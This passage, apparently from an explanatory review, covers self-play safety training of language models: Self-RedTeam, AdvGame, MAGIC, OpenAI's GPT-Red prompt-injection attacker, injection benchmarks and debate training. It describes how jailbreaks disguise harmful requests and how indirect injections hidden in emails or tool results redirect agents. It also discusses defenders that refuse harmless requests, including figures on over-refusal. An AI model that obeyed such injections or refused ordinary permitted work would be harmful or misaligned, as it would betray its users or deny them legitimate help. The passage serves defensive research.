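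After one round of SWE-growth training, a student solved 65 problems it had previously failed, but failed 44 it had previously solved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. Repeated runs of both versions would show which losses were real and whether they had anything in common. Increasing the starting set from 101 repository issues to 1,000 raised the best score on SWE-bench Pro from 32.0% to 33.3%, but lowered it on a benchmark of general command-line tasks from 17.5% to 16.1%.

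### How far the likeness to Go extends

Like KataGo's weakness, the decline that Choi and colleagues found appears to come from too little practice on cases that self-play rarely produces. In both systems, the problem does not show up in self-play results, and examples from outside self-play reduce it.

The failures are much less alike. KataGo lost almost every game to the cyclic attack, whereas the self-play model still fixed nearly a third of the human bugs in the experiment with the lowest scores. Its average score in that experiment was 20.9%, below the base model's 25.8%, so it had become a weaker bug fixer overall rather than a strong one with a hidden flaw. Nobody has identified a simple family of bugs that ordinary programmers can fix but a self-trained model almost never fixes.

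Nobody has trained an adversary against one of these fixers either. The generator is a poor substitute for an adversary because it loses reward when the fixer fails every time. A better test would freeze the fixer and reward a new generator for bugs that the base model can repair but the fixer cannot. If such bugs were easy to find, shared a recognisable pattern and kept reappearing in new forms after further training, they would be a much closer equivalent to the cyclic attack.

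## One model as both attacker and defender in safety training

In code repair, the bug-writer loses reward when it writes a bug that the fixer can never repair. Self-play for safety is closer to Go, because the attacker does best when the defender always fails. The defender has to resist these attacks, known as red-teaming, while still answering ordinary requests.

In June 2025, Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One language model plays both attacker and defender, so every training step that changes the attacker also changes the defender. Critics argue that this makes the model too easy an opponent for itself, and several later systems keep the roles separate.

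### How Self-RedTeam works

The training starts from 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half harmless, taken from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender. The rest go through these steps:

1. The model, with instructions to act as the attacker, rewrites the seed. A harmful request should stay harmful but look innocent, and a harmless one should stay harmless but look suspicious.
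2. The same model, with instructions to act as the defender, answers the rewritten request. Each role can reason first, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning.
3. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The defender receives a reward based on these verdicts, and the attacker receives the negative of that reward.
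5. Training updates the one set of weights on the text from both roles.

The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
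| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the intent of the seed, and both roles earn one for following the required format.

### A safety guarantee at equilibrium

Part of the case for this design is a theorem about a simpler version of the game. A judge scores each answer between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. According to the theorem, the defender's answer to every possible request then scores at least 0, which means that every answer is safe.

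To prove this, suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some request at equilibrium. The attacker could send that request every time and keep the defender's score at −1, so the defender's equilibrium score must be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by changing its strategy, so the two players are not at equilibrium.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

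- An unsafe answer scores −1, and any safe answer scores at least 0.
- The defender can always refuse, and a refusal always counts as safe.
- The judge is right. Otherwise, the defender is safe only in the judge's opinion.
- The attacker can send any request, however unusual.
- Training reaches an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee this.
- One player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The rewards for format and intent break this rule, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat them as limits on what each player may do. The guarantee then covers only attackers that stay within those limits.

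The proof also treats the defender as giving one fixed answer to each request, whereas language models usually pick among many possible answers at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose a safe and helpful answer to some request scores 1, an unsafe answer scores −1, and a refusal scores 0. A defender that answers safely half the time and unsafely the other half averages 0, the same as if it refused. If the attacker already holds the defender to 0 with other requests, it gains nothing by sending this one, so the defender can be at equilibrium while answering this request unsafely half the time.

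Wen and colleagues use a stricter condition, called subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every request, including those the attacker never sends. A defender that meets this condition gives only safe answers. However, training corrects only the answers to requests that come up, so reaching this condition faces the same coverage problem as in Go.

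### Safer answers and more varied attacks

Self-RedTeam made models safer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that had already received safety training. The first four rows give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Original model | Defender trained alone | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
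| HarmBench, precomputed attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, role-play attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The defender trained alone practised on a fixed set of attacks. Both trained versions also learned from 30,000 ordinary examples that the original model had written. Without these examples, self-play reduced the WildJailbreak figure further, to 27.2%, but the model's score on a test of conversational quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0.

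Results from self-play again overstated how safe the models were. By the end of training, the defender's answers to its own attacker were almost always harmless, but the five models that Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The original models had given harmful answers to between 68% and 99% of them, so self-play reduced this weakness rather than causing it.

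The gains also extended to attacks that adapt to the model's answers. PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines a request, succeeded against the 14B model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam's training used only single requests, so the smaller gain against X-Teaming is not surprising.

Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. In an earlier version of the paper, variety measured by similarity of meaning increased by 21.8%. This is probably because a defender that keeps learning will eventually stop a repeated attack, so the attacker has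 to find another one.

This is better than what happened in KataGo's self-play, where nothing in training gave either copy an incentive to try the cyclic attack. But GPT-4o sorted the attacks into a fixed list of 35 tactics, so the count cannot show which kinds of attack are missing from both the list and the training. A changing opponent was also not enough by itself to keep the attacks varied, since self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) trained a separate attacker and defender in turn, and the attacks still tended to become less varied.

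Defenders seem to benefit from training on varied attacks. In *CHASE* (2026), a defender trained on attacks that a learning attacker had discovered also resisted five unfamiliar kinds of attack, while an otherwise identical defender trained on a single fixed family of attacks did not.

### Refusing everything

A defender can satisfy the theorem and still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows this using the theorem's own scores: −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one and exactly 0 for a refusal.

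Suppose the attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no safe answer scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, and it can't do better by answering, which risks a −1. The attacker can't do better by changing its requests either, because nothing it sends will bring a refusing defender below 0. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

A perfect defender, which refuses malicious requests and answers all others helpfully, is also at equilibrium with this attacker. It scores 0 too, so the reward does not favor it over the useless defender.

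This is a valid criticism of the theorem, but it applies less to the training that Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran. Half of their seeds are harmless, and refusing a harmless request lowers the defender's score. With the values in the first table and equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only harmful requests averages 2. So refusing everything is not an equilibrium as long as the attacker keeps harmless requests harmless, which its reward encourages.

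The trained 14B model answered XSTest's harmless requests about as often as the original. The penalty does not always work this well. After self-play training without private reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.4% before training. With private reasoning and the ordinary examples, it answered 93.6%.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two co-authors with Self-RedTeam, extends the criticism to multi-turn conversations. It proves that refusing everything is optimal if the game rewards only safety, and proposes looking for the most helpful defender among those that never fail.

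### How shared weights connect the roles

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. Let g_D be the direction in which training moves the weights to improve the defender's answers, and g_A the direction that improves the attacker's requests. If training takes a small step of size η along g_D, a first-order expansion gives the effect on the attacker:

change in the attacker's score ≈ η(g_A · g_D) − η(g_D · g_D)

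The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposing directions and zero when they are at right angles. The last term is ordinary competition, in which a better defender leaves the attacker worse off, as would also happen with two separate models. The term g_A · g_D exists only because the roles share weights.

Suppose both directions have length 1. If they are at right angles, the attacker loses η, as it would with separate models. If the angle is 120 degrees, the inner product is −0.5 and the attacker loses 1.5η, because the step that improved the defence also made the model worse at writing attacks. If the angle is 60 degrees, the attacker loses 0.5η.

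La Malfa and colleagues expect the attacker and defender roles to conflict. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They conclude that these updates interfere with each other and leave the model with a poor compromise between the two roles.

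The conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Any attacker that learns from rewards will move away from attacks that fail, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. The derivation by La Malfa and colleagues also leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role it is playing. With those instructions, the model has two separate sets of probabilities, one for requests given a seed and another for answers given a request. Making a request less likely in the attacker's role does not have to make a refusal less likely in the defender's role. A large network may be able to learn both with little interference, so the strength of the coupling has to be measured, which they did not do.

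*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another system that uses one set of weights as both attacker and defender. It presents the opposing pressures on those weights as a way to make the model inventive in attack and robust in defence, rather than as a fault.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Training one role can then affect the other only by changing the text the other has to deal with. The adapters add roughly 1% to 3% to the size of the model.

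They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the two smaller sizes, they also compared the attackers on 100 harmful seeds, and GPT-5.4 judged which attacks drew out substantial harmful help.

| Attacker | Target | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Base model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Base model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
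| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The reported advantage of the separate attackers is around 15 percentage points against the base model and 10 in cross-play, where each attacker faces the other method's defender. The first comparison is cleaner because both attackers face the same target. In cross-play, a higher success rate could mean a stronger attacker or a weaker defender. Part of the difference at 3B is simply that the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a complete request.

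Self-play appears to have made the defenders more robust. In the same figures, the separate attackers succeeded less often against Self-RedTeam's defenders than against the base models, particularly at 3B. But these attackers had trained against their own partners. An attacker trained against a frozen Self-RedTeam defender would be a harder test and the closest equivalent to the attack on KataGo.

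The evidence for separate defenders is weaker and depends on the size of the model. The next table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Test | Base model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
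| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters were clearly better at 3B, but at 14B Self-RedTeam was better on five of the seven tests with harmful requests. If sharing weights between attacker and defender seriously weakened training at every size, the separate adapters should have kept their lead. Larger models may be better at keeping the roles apart.

Self-RedTeam also trains all the weights, while the separate adapters change very few, so the comparison mixes the effect of sharing a model with the effect of training more weights. Training all the weights of a small model can damage other abilities. At 3B parameters, Self-RedTeam's average on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the model with separate adapters scored 73.8%. A single adapter shared by both roles would separate the two effects, but La Malfa and colleagues did not test one.

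Separate weights don't stop models from refusing too much, either. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues trained separate adapters for newer models on multi-turn attacks. On WildJailbreak, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.6-35B fell from 15.4% to 7.3% after training, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma 4, these refusals rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

### AdvGame and MAGIC

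Two other systems use complete, separate models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues present AdvGame, which they first released in December 2025, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026). They argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks must be unsafe as a defender. This is too strong, since a model can behave differently under different instructions. But a user might find a prompt that makes a shared model act as the attacker, and developers who train the two separately can avoid that risk by releasing only the defender.

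Separate models also allow different starting points. The safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with the safety training removed as the attacker. A single shared model would have had to write attacks and also respond safely to them from the start.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins if it makes the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. Their judge compares pairs of answers, which they consider more reliable than scoring each answer separately.

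MAGIC, from February 2026, keeps a mostly zero-sum reward but trains the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. It first trains the attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, so the attacker doesn't start from scratch.

Both studies compared their defenders with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. They used different judges, so the attack success rates in this table are comparable only within a row.

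| Study | Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Paulus and colleagues | HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Wen and colleagues | HarmBench | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% |

These are large improvements, but separate weights probably account for only part of them. When Paulus and colleagues changed their judge to score answers one at a time, the WildJailbreak figure rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When they generated training text with the latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones, it rose to 49.5%, worse than Self-RedTeam. Both versions still used separate models. Freezing the attacker raised the figure only to 16.6%, so the attacker's continued learning mattered less than either of these choices.

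MAGIC's results suggest a different benefit from a learning attacker. With a frozen attacker, the WildJailbreak figure was lower, at 12.7%, but the defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for full MAGIC. Training against a learning attacker therefore seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but less resistant to disguised attacks. Multi-turn attacks remained a serious weakness, with X-Teaming succeeding on 94.9% of harmful seeds against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC.

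### Shared weights in Go

KataGo also uses a single network for both sides, yet it became far stronger than any human. But Black and White need the same knowledge. A more accurate estimate of whether a group will survive helps both, so the updates for the two colours are unlikely to conflict. KataGo's success therefore doesn't refute La Malfa and colleagues' argument about opposing roles, and their argument doesn't explain the cyclic weakness.

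In Go, using one model for both sides left their shared mistakes unpunished, because both sides evaluated a ring of stones as safe. Self-RedTeam's attacker depends less on its own evaluations, because it can try a request without predicting that it will work and learn from the judge's verdict. But training cannot correct a weakness that the attacker never tests. If the base model has little knowledge of some subject or language, it may be bad at recognising harmful requests in that area and also unlikely to write them.

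Giving the roles separate weights may not solve this problem. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were trained separately from KataGo, yet people have beaten both with the cyclic attack. Two adapters on the same frozen model have even more in common, since they share nearly everything the model learned before self-play. Training one attacker against many different defenders, as *GPT-Red* does, may provide more independent opposition. Shared mistakes are also a concern in debate when one model argues both sides.

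## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against many defenders

Self-RedTeam's attacker faces only the model whose weights it shares. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a single attacker that trains against many defenders and stays separate from the models OpenAI releases.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, an attempt to make a language model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. A direct injection appears in the chat, while an indirect one appears in material the model reads as it works, such as an email or a web page.

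### How the training works

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training reuses ordinary tasks for AI agents, such as searching the web or editing code, and lets the attacker alter part of what the defender will read. As *GPT-Red* describes it, a typical round goes like this:

1. The system picks a task and one of the defenders. It also picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
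2. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender reacts and can revise the attack until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. The attacker submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs and checks that the attack follows the rules. One that breaks them earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
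6. Training updates both models.

The rules let the attacker change only things that a real attacker could reach. In indirect attacks, for instance, it may alter only one tool result or a few unprotected files. The defender's reward also depends on finishing its task, which discourages it from refusing everything, a problem raised in the previous section.

OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. The tasks included browsing, email, calendars, coding and calls to outside software.

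GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI most wanted to protect, was not one of the defenders GPT-Red trained against. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the attacker finished training before it wrote injections for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-Red could still refine an individual attack by trying it out, but it was apparently no longer learning new strategies as its target improved. In this respect, GPT-5.6's training resembles adding cyclic positions to KataGo's games more than it resembles self-play.

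GPT-Red's precursors were first used in training with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Either way, GPT-5.5 had already been trained against such attackers, so comparing it with GPT-5.6 does not show what a model would be like without this training.

### One defender or many

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's researchers trained the attacker against one defender. The attacker often went into mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, countered this.

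An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose three defenders each have a different weakness, and an attack aimed at one defender's weakness works on it 90% of the time and on the other two 10% of the time. An attacker that faces only the first defender can repeat one attack and succeed 90% of the time. Against all three, repeating that attack would succeed only about 37% of the time, whereas an attacker that probed each defender and chose its attack to match would still reach 90%. The incentive to probe disappears if a single attack works on every defender, which is why the defenders need different strengths.

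OpenAI checked this by training an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which is good evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender. It is weaker evidence that the attacks were diverse, because two attacks can exploit different quirks of two models and still belong to the same general kind. The claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are diverse rests on the researchers' own reading of examples.

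Whether the defenders keep learning also seems to matter. Attackers trained against defenders that did not learn became good mainly at beating the defender they had practised on. They did worse on defenders held out of training and were more prone to mode collapse. OpenAI mentions this result without giving figures and calls the single-defender experiments preliminary, so neither finding shows how large the effect is.

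A controlled experiment on direct injections gives firmer evidence that a learning attacker helps the defender. The researchers trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests outside its training. Later versions of the attacker also beat earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the two were not simply cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

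The idea of training against a population predates GPT-Red. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that defences kept failing against new adversaries because the victim had met too few kinds of opponent. They trained victims against populations of opponents in two simple simulated games, then trained new adversaries against those victims. The adversaries could still find exploits but needed more training to do so, and larger populations gave more protection.

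Czempin and Gleave trained the victim against many opponents, whereas OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders. GPT-5.6 then learned mostly from that one attacker, whose attacks must be as varied as those of a population. OpenAI intends this, and argues that a sufficiently varied attacker removes the need for many specialised ones. But the defenders that OpenAI names are all its own GPT models, and it developed GPT-Red from one too. If GPT models share a weakness that GPT-Red never tests, adding more GPT defenders will not expose it.

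### GPT-5.6 on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at several distances from its training. The family has three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The particular tasks | 0.05% of attacks on Sol succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | Stronger attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
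| Repeated injection exercise | The scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attack set | The scenarios and the attackers | No attack succeeded |

GPT-5.6's scores don't get worse down the table, although they should if it had only memorised the attacks in its training. This is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks, because the attacks differ in strength as well as novelty.

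To test GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks, the researchers measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This test is harder than one that includes every attack, so resisting more than half of the attacks is a substantial achievement. Some of the failures may also be grading errors, which OpenAI acknowledges in all of these tests.

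The repeated exercise uses GPT-Red as the attacker in scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. These scenarios differ from the ones GPT-Red trained on, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A low success rate therefore shows that GPT-5.6 can resist a familiar attacker in new scenarios.

The counting method also makes the result look better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as successful attacks divided by all of the attacker's queries to the defender. If GPT-Red tried fifty versions of an attack in one scenario and two worked, it would have broken the scenario, but the rate would be only 4%. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios and human attackers broke 13%, according to the announcement. The share of scenarios broken for GPT-5.6 would be more informative than the reported rate of below 4%.

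The human attack set is the furthest from GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of it. One attack appeared to succeed, but only because of a grading mistake. However, people wrote these attacks against older models in the 2025 competition and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. The test therefore shows that the old attacks no longer work, but it provides little evidence of what the same people could do with another try.

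OpenAI's other tests of known attacks have a similar limit. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of a set of attacks on search and function-calling, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. On an easier set aimed at connected services such as email, GPT-5.5 and Sol both had perfect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports another perfect score for an updated version of Sol in August, so that test no longer distinguishes each model from the next.

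None of these results isolates the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The small controlled experiment shows that the method works, but not how much of GPT-5.6's improvement comes from it.

### Gaps that OpenAI acknowledges

GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or span several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help that a model's content policy forbids. OpenAI plans to broaden all three. Its researchers also warn that outscoring people against GPT-5.1 does not make GPT-Red better than them in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

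One result in the system card fits these gaps. On OpenAI's test of jailbreaks that adapt and escalate over several turns, where two of the gaps overlap, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI reports improvements on every test of prompt injection. We would expect this if robustness improves mainly against the kinds of attack the attacker was trained on. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI is still changing the jailbreak test and describes its results as directional.

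### A competitor's test

Results from outside OpenAI are less favorable. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted success rates for attackers given 15 attempts: 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, measured GPT-5.6 and reported the figures in the system card for Claude Opus 5. It used the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which it developed with the security company Gray Swan, other AI developers, and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. Contestants looked for attacks on leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of the attacks they found, selected because they tended to work on more than one model.

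This comparison deserves some caution because Anthropic chose which benchmark to publish, helped to build it and ran the models itself. It also tested Claude without extra safeguards, but tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have safeguards of their own. That difference would, if anything, have helped GPT-5.6.

Even so, the results show that attacks written by people get through to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that such attacks can be resisted, since Opus 5 resisted nearly all of them. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is probably the most reliable part, because Anthropic has less at stake in it than in the comparison with Claude. It shows almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas in OpenAI's own exercise with GPT-Red, each new model did better than the last.

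The two tests also rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the rates for GPT-Red, which come from OpenAI's indirect tests.

| Model | GPT-Red, average over attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

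Luna looks like the most robust of the three against GPT-Red but is by far the least robust on the benchmark. The differences in the GPT-Red column are small and may be partly noise. But Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol on the benchmark, which would be surprising if GPT-Red's success rate were a good guide to how models handle attacks by people. At the least, a low success rate for GPT-Red cannot replace a test with other attackers.

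### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The Gray Swan benchmark is limited too, because its attacks are fixed, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates close to zero. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cite this study as a reason to test with attackers that adapt.

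Anthropic's tests of its own models show the same danger. On the fixed benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 only 2.6% of the time. In Anthropic's adaptive test of web browsing, with no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of their attempts and broke 71 of 129 scenarios. The browsing test used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded.

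An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts it gets. In an adaptive coding test on Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. The second figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports these adaptive tests only for Claude models, so they do not show how GPT-5.6 would compare.

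Other outside evidence is limited. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of attacks on AI agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. As a security company, it has an interest in showing that the threat is real, and a collection of successful attacks doesn't show whether training against GPT-Red made a model easier or harder to break.

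For OpenAI's later models, indirect injection still seems to be the harder problem. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT consultancy, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections but failed in 8.5% of indirect tests, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Figures in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), taken from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October system card, imply that GPT-6 Sol failed in 2.87% of indirect tests and GPT-6 Luna in 4.20%. If OpenAI kept the test the same, Sol did slightly better than the GPT-5.6 model of the same name, and Luna did slightly worse. These figures are second-hand, and those for Astra and Sol may come from different tests, so they are too weak to establish a trend.

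### Is this the pattern from Go?

KataGo learned to beat the adversary in its training data, then lost to newly trained ones. At first sight, GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern. The attacker it trained against succeeded less than 4% of the time, compared with 20% for attackers absent from its training.

Most of that contrast comes from the number of attempts. The rate for GPT-Red is an average over single attempts, while the 20% is the chance of at least one success in 15. Anthropic also reports that a single attempt from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, slightly below GPT-Red's 3.77%. The scenarios differ, so the small gap means little, but these rates show no sign of the jump in success that a new adversary produced in Go.

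The benchmark did not test GPT-5.6 against fresh adversaries either, because its attacks date from early 2026, before the model was released, and nobody adjusted them to it. GPT-5.5 was just as vulnerable. The weaknesses are therefore most likely old ones that training against GPT-Red did not remove, rather than new ones that it created.

The likeness to Go is closer in another respect. The extra training helped against GPT-Red but hardly at all against this collection of human attacks, much as each repair to KataGo protected it mainly against the attacks it covered. The failures also seem to be concentrated. If every attempt on Sol had the same 3.1% chance of working, independently of the others, then 15 attempts would succeed with probability

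1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38

The measured rate is 20%, roughly half of that, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others and repeated attempts often succeed in the same ones. Either a blind spot or ordinary differences in difficulty would produce this pattern. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the scenarios where Sol fails share something that people or weaker models handle easily.

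No published study appears to have trained a new attacker against a frozen GPT-5.6. The most useful experiment would compare two copies of one base model, only one of which had been trained against GPT-Red's attacks. The new attacker should come from a different family of models, so that it does not share GPT-Red's tendencies. Czempin and Gleave's measure would suit this experiment. If the attacker needed ten times as much training to break the copy trained against GPT-Red, that copy's training would have given it real but incomplete protection. If the attacker broke both copies equally quickly, the training would have taught the model little beyond how to resist GPT-Red.

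## Debate training and the fixed judge

GPT-Red is rewarded when its attack visibly works. Many tasks, such as writing a literature review or a research plan, have no such check, so a developer may train a model on them by using another language model as a judge to score the answers. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is that fooling the judge is often easier than doing the task well. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer is wrong.

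Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not check a whole answer could still follow an argument about it, if the debaters narrowed their disagreement to a step simple enough to check. On its own, a judge with limited computing power can check solutions to problems in the class NP, where every correct solution comes with a short proof. The paper proves that with two debaters arguing in turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. But the theorem assumes perfect play, as Guan and Hou point out in *When Debate Fails* (2026), and training may not produce it.

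### How a flaw can survive a debate

In the usual setup, one model plays both debaters. The proposer writes a solution to a problem, and the critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge decides whether the solution is correct. The proposer earns r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic earns 1 − r. Training updates the shared weights on the text from both roles.

A wrong answer loses reward only if the critic notices the flaw, explains it and convinces the judge. The critic has the same weights as the proposer, so it may overlook the same flaws, much as both copies of KataGo misjudge a ring of stones.

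Even a small gap in what the critic notices can become important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge alone would accept half of all wrong answers. The critic catches 90% of ordinary errors, and the judge always believes the critic when it catches one. But the critic never catches one kind of error, which makes up 10% of the total. The judge then accepts 5% of the ordinary errors and 50% of the overlooked kind, so the overlooked kind accounts for just over half of the wrong answers that earn a reward. Further training could push the proposer towards that kind of error.

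The judge's weaknesses are a separate problem because both debaters can learn to exploit them. The proposer can learn phrases that make the judge accept wrong answers, and the critic can learn phrases that make the judge reject correct ones.

### Debate against training without a critic

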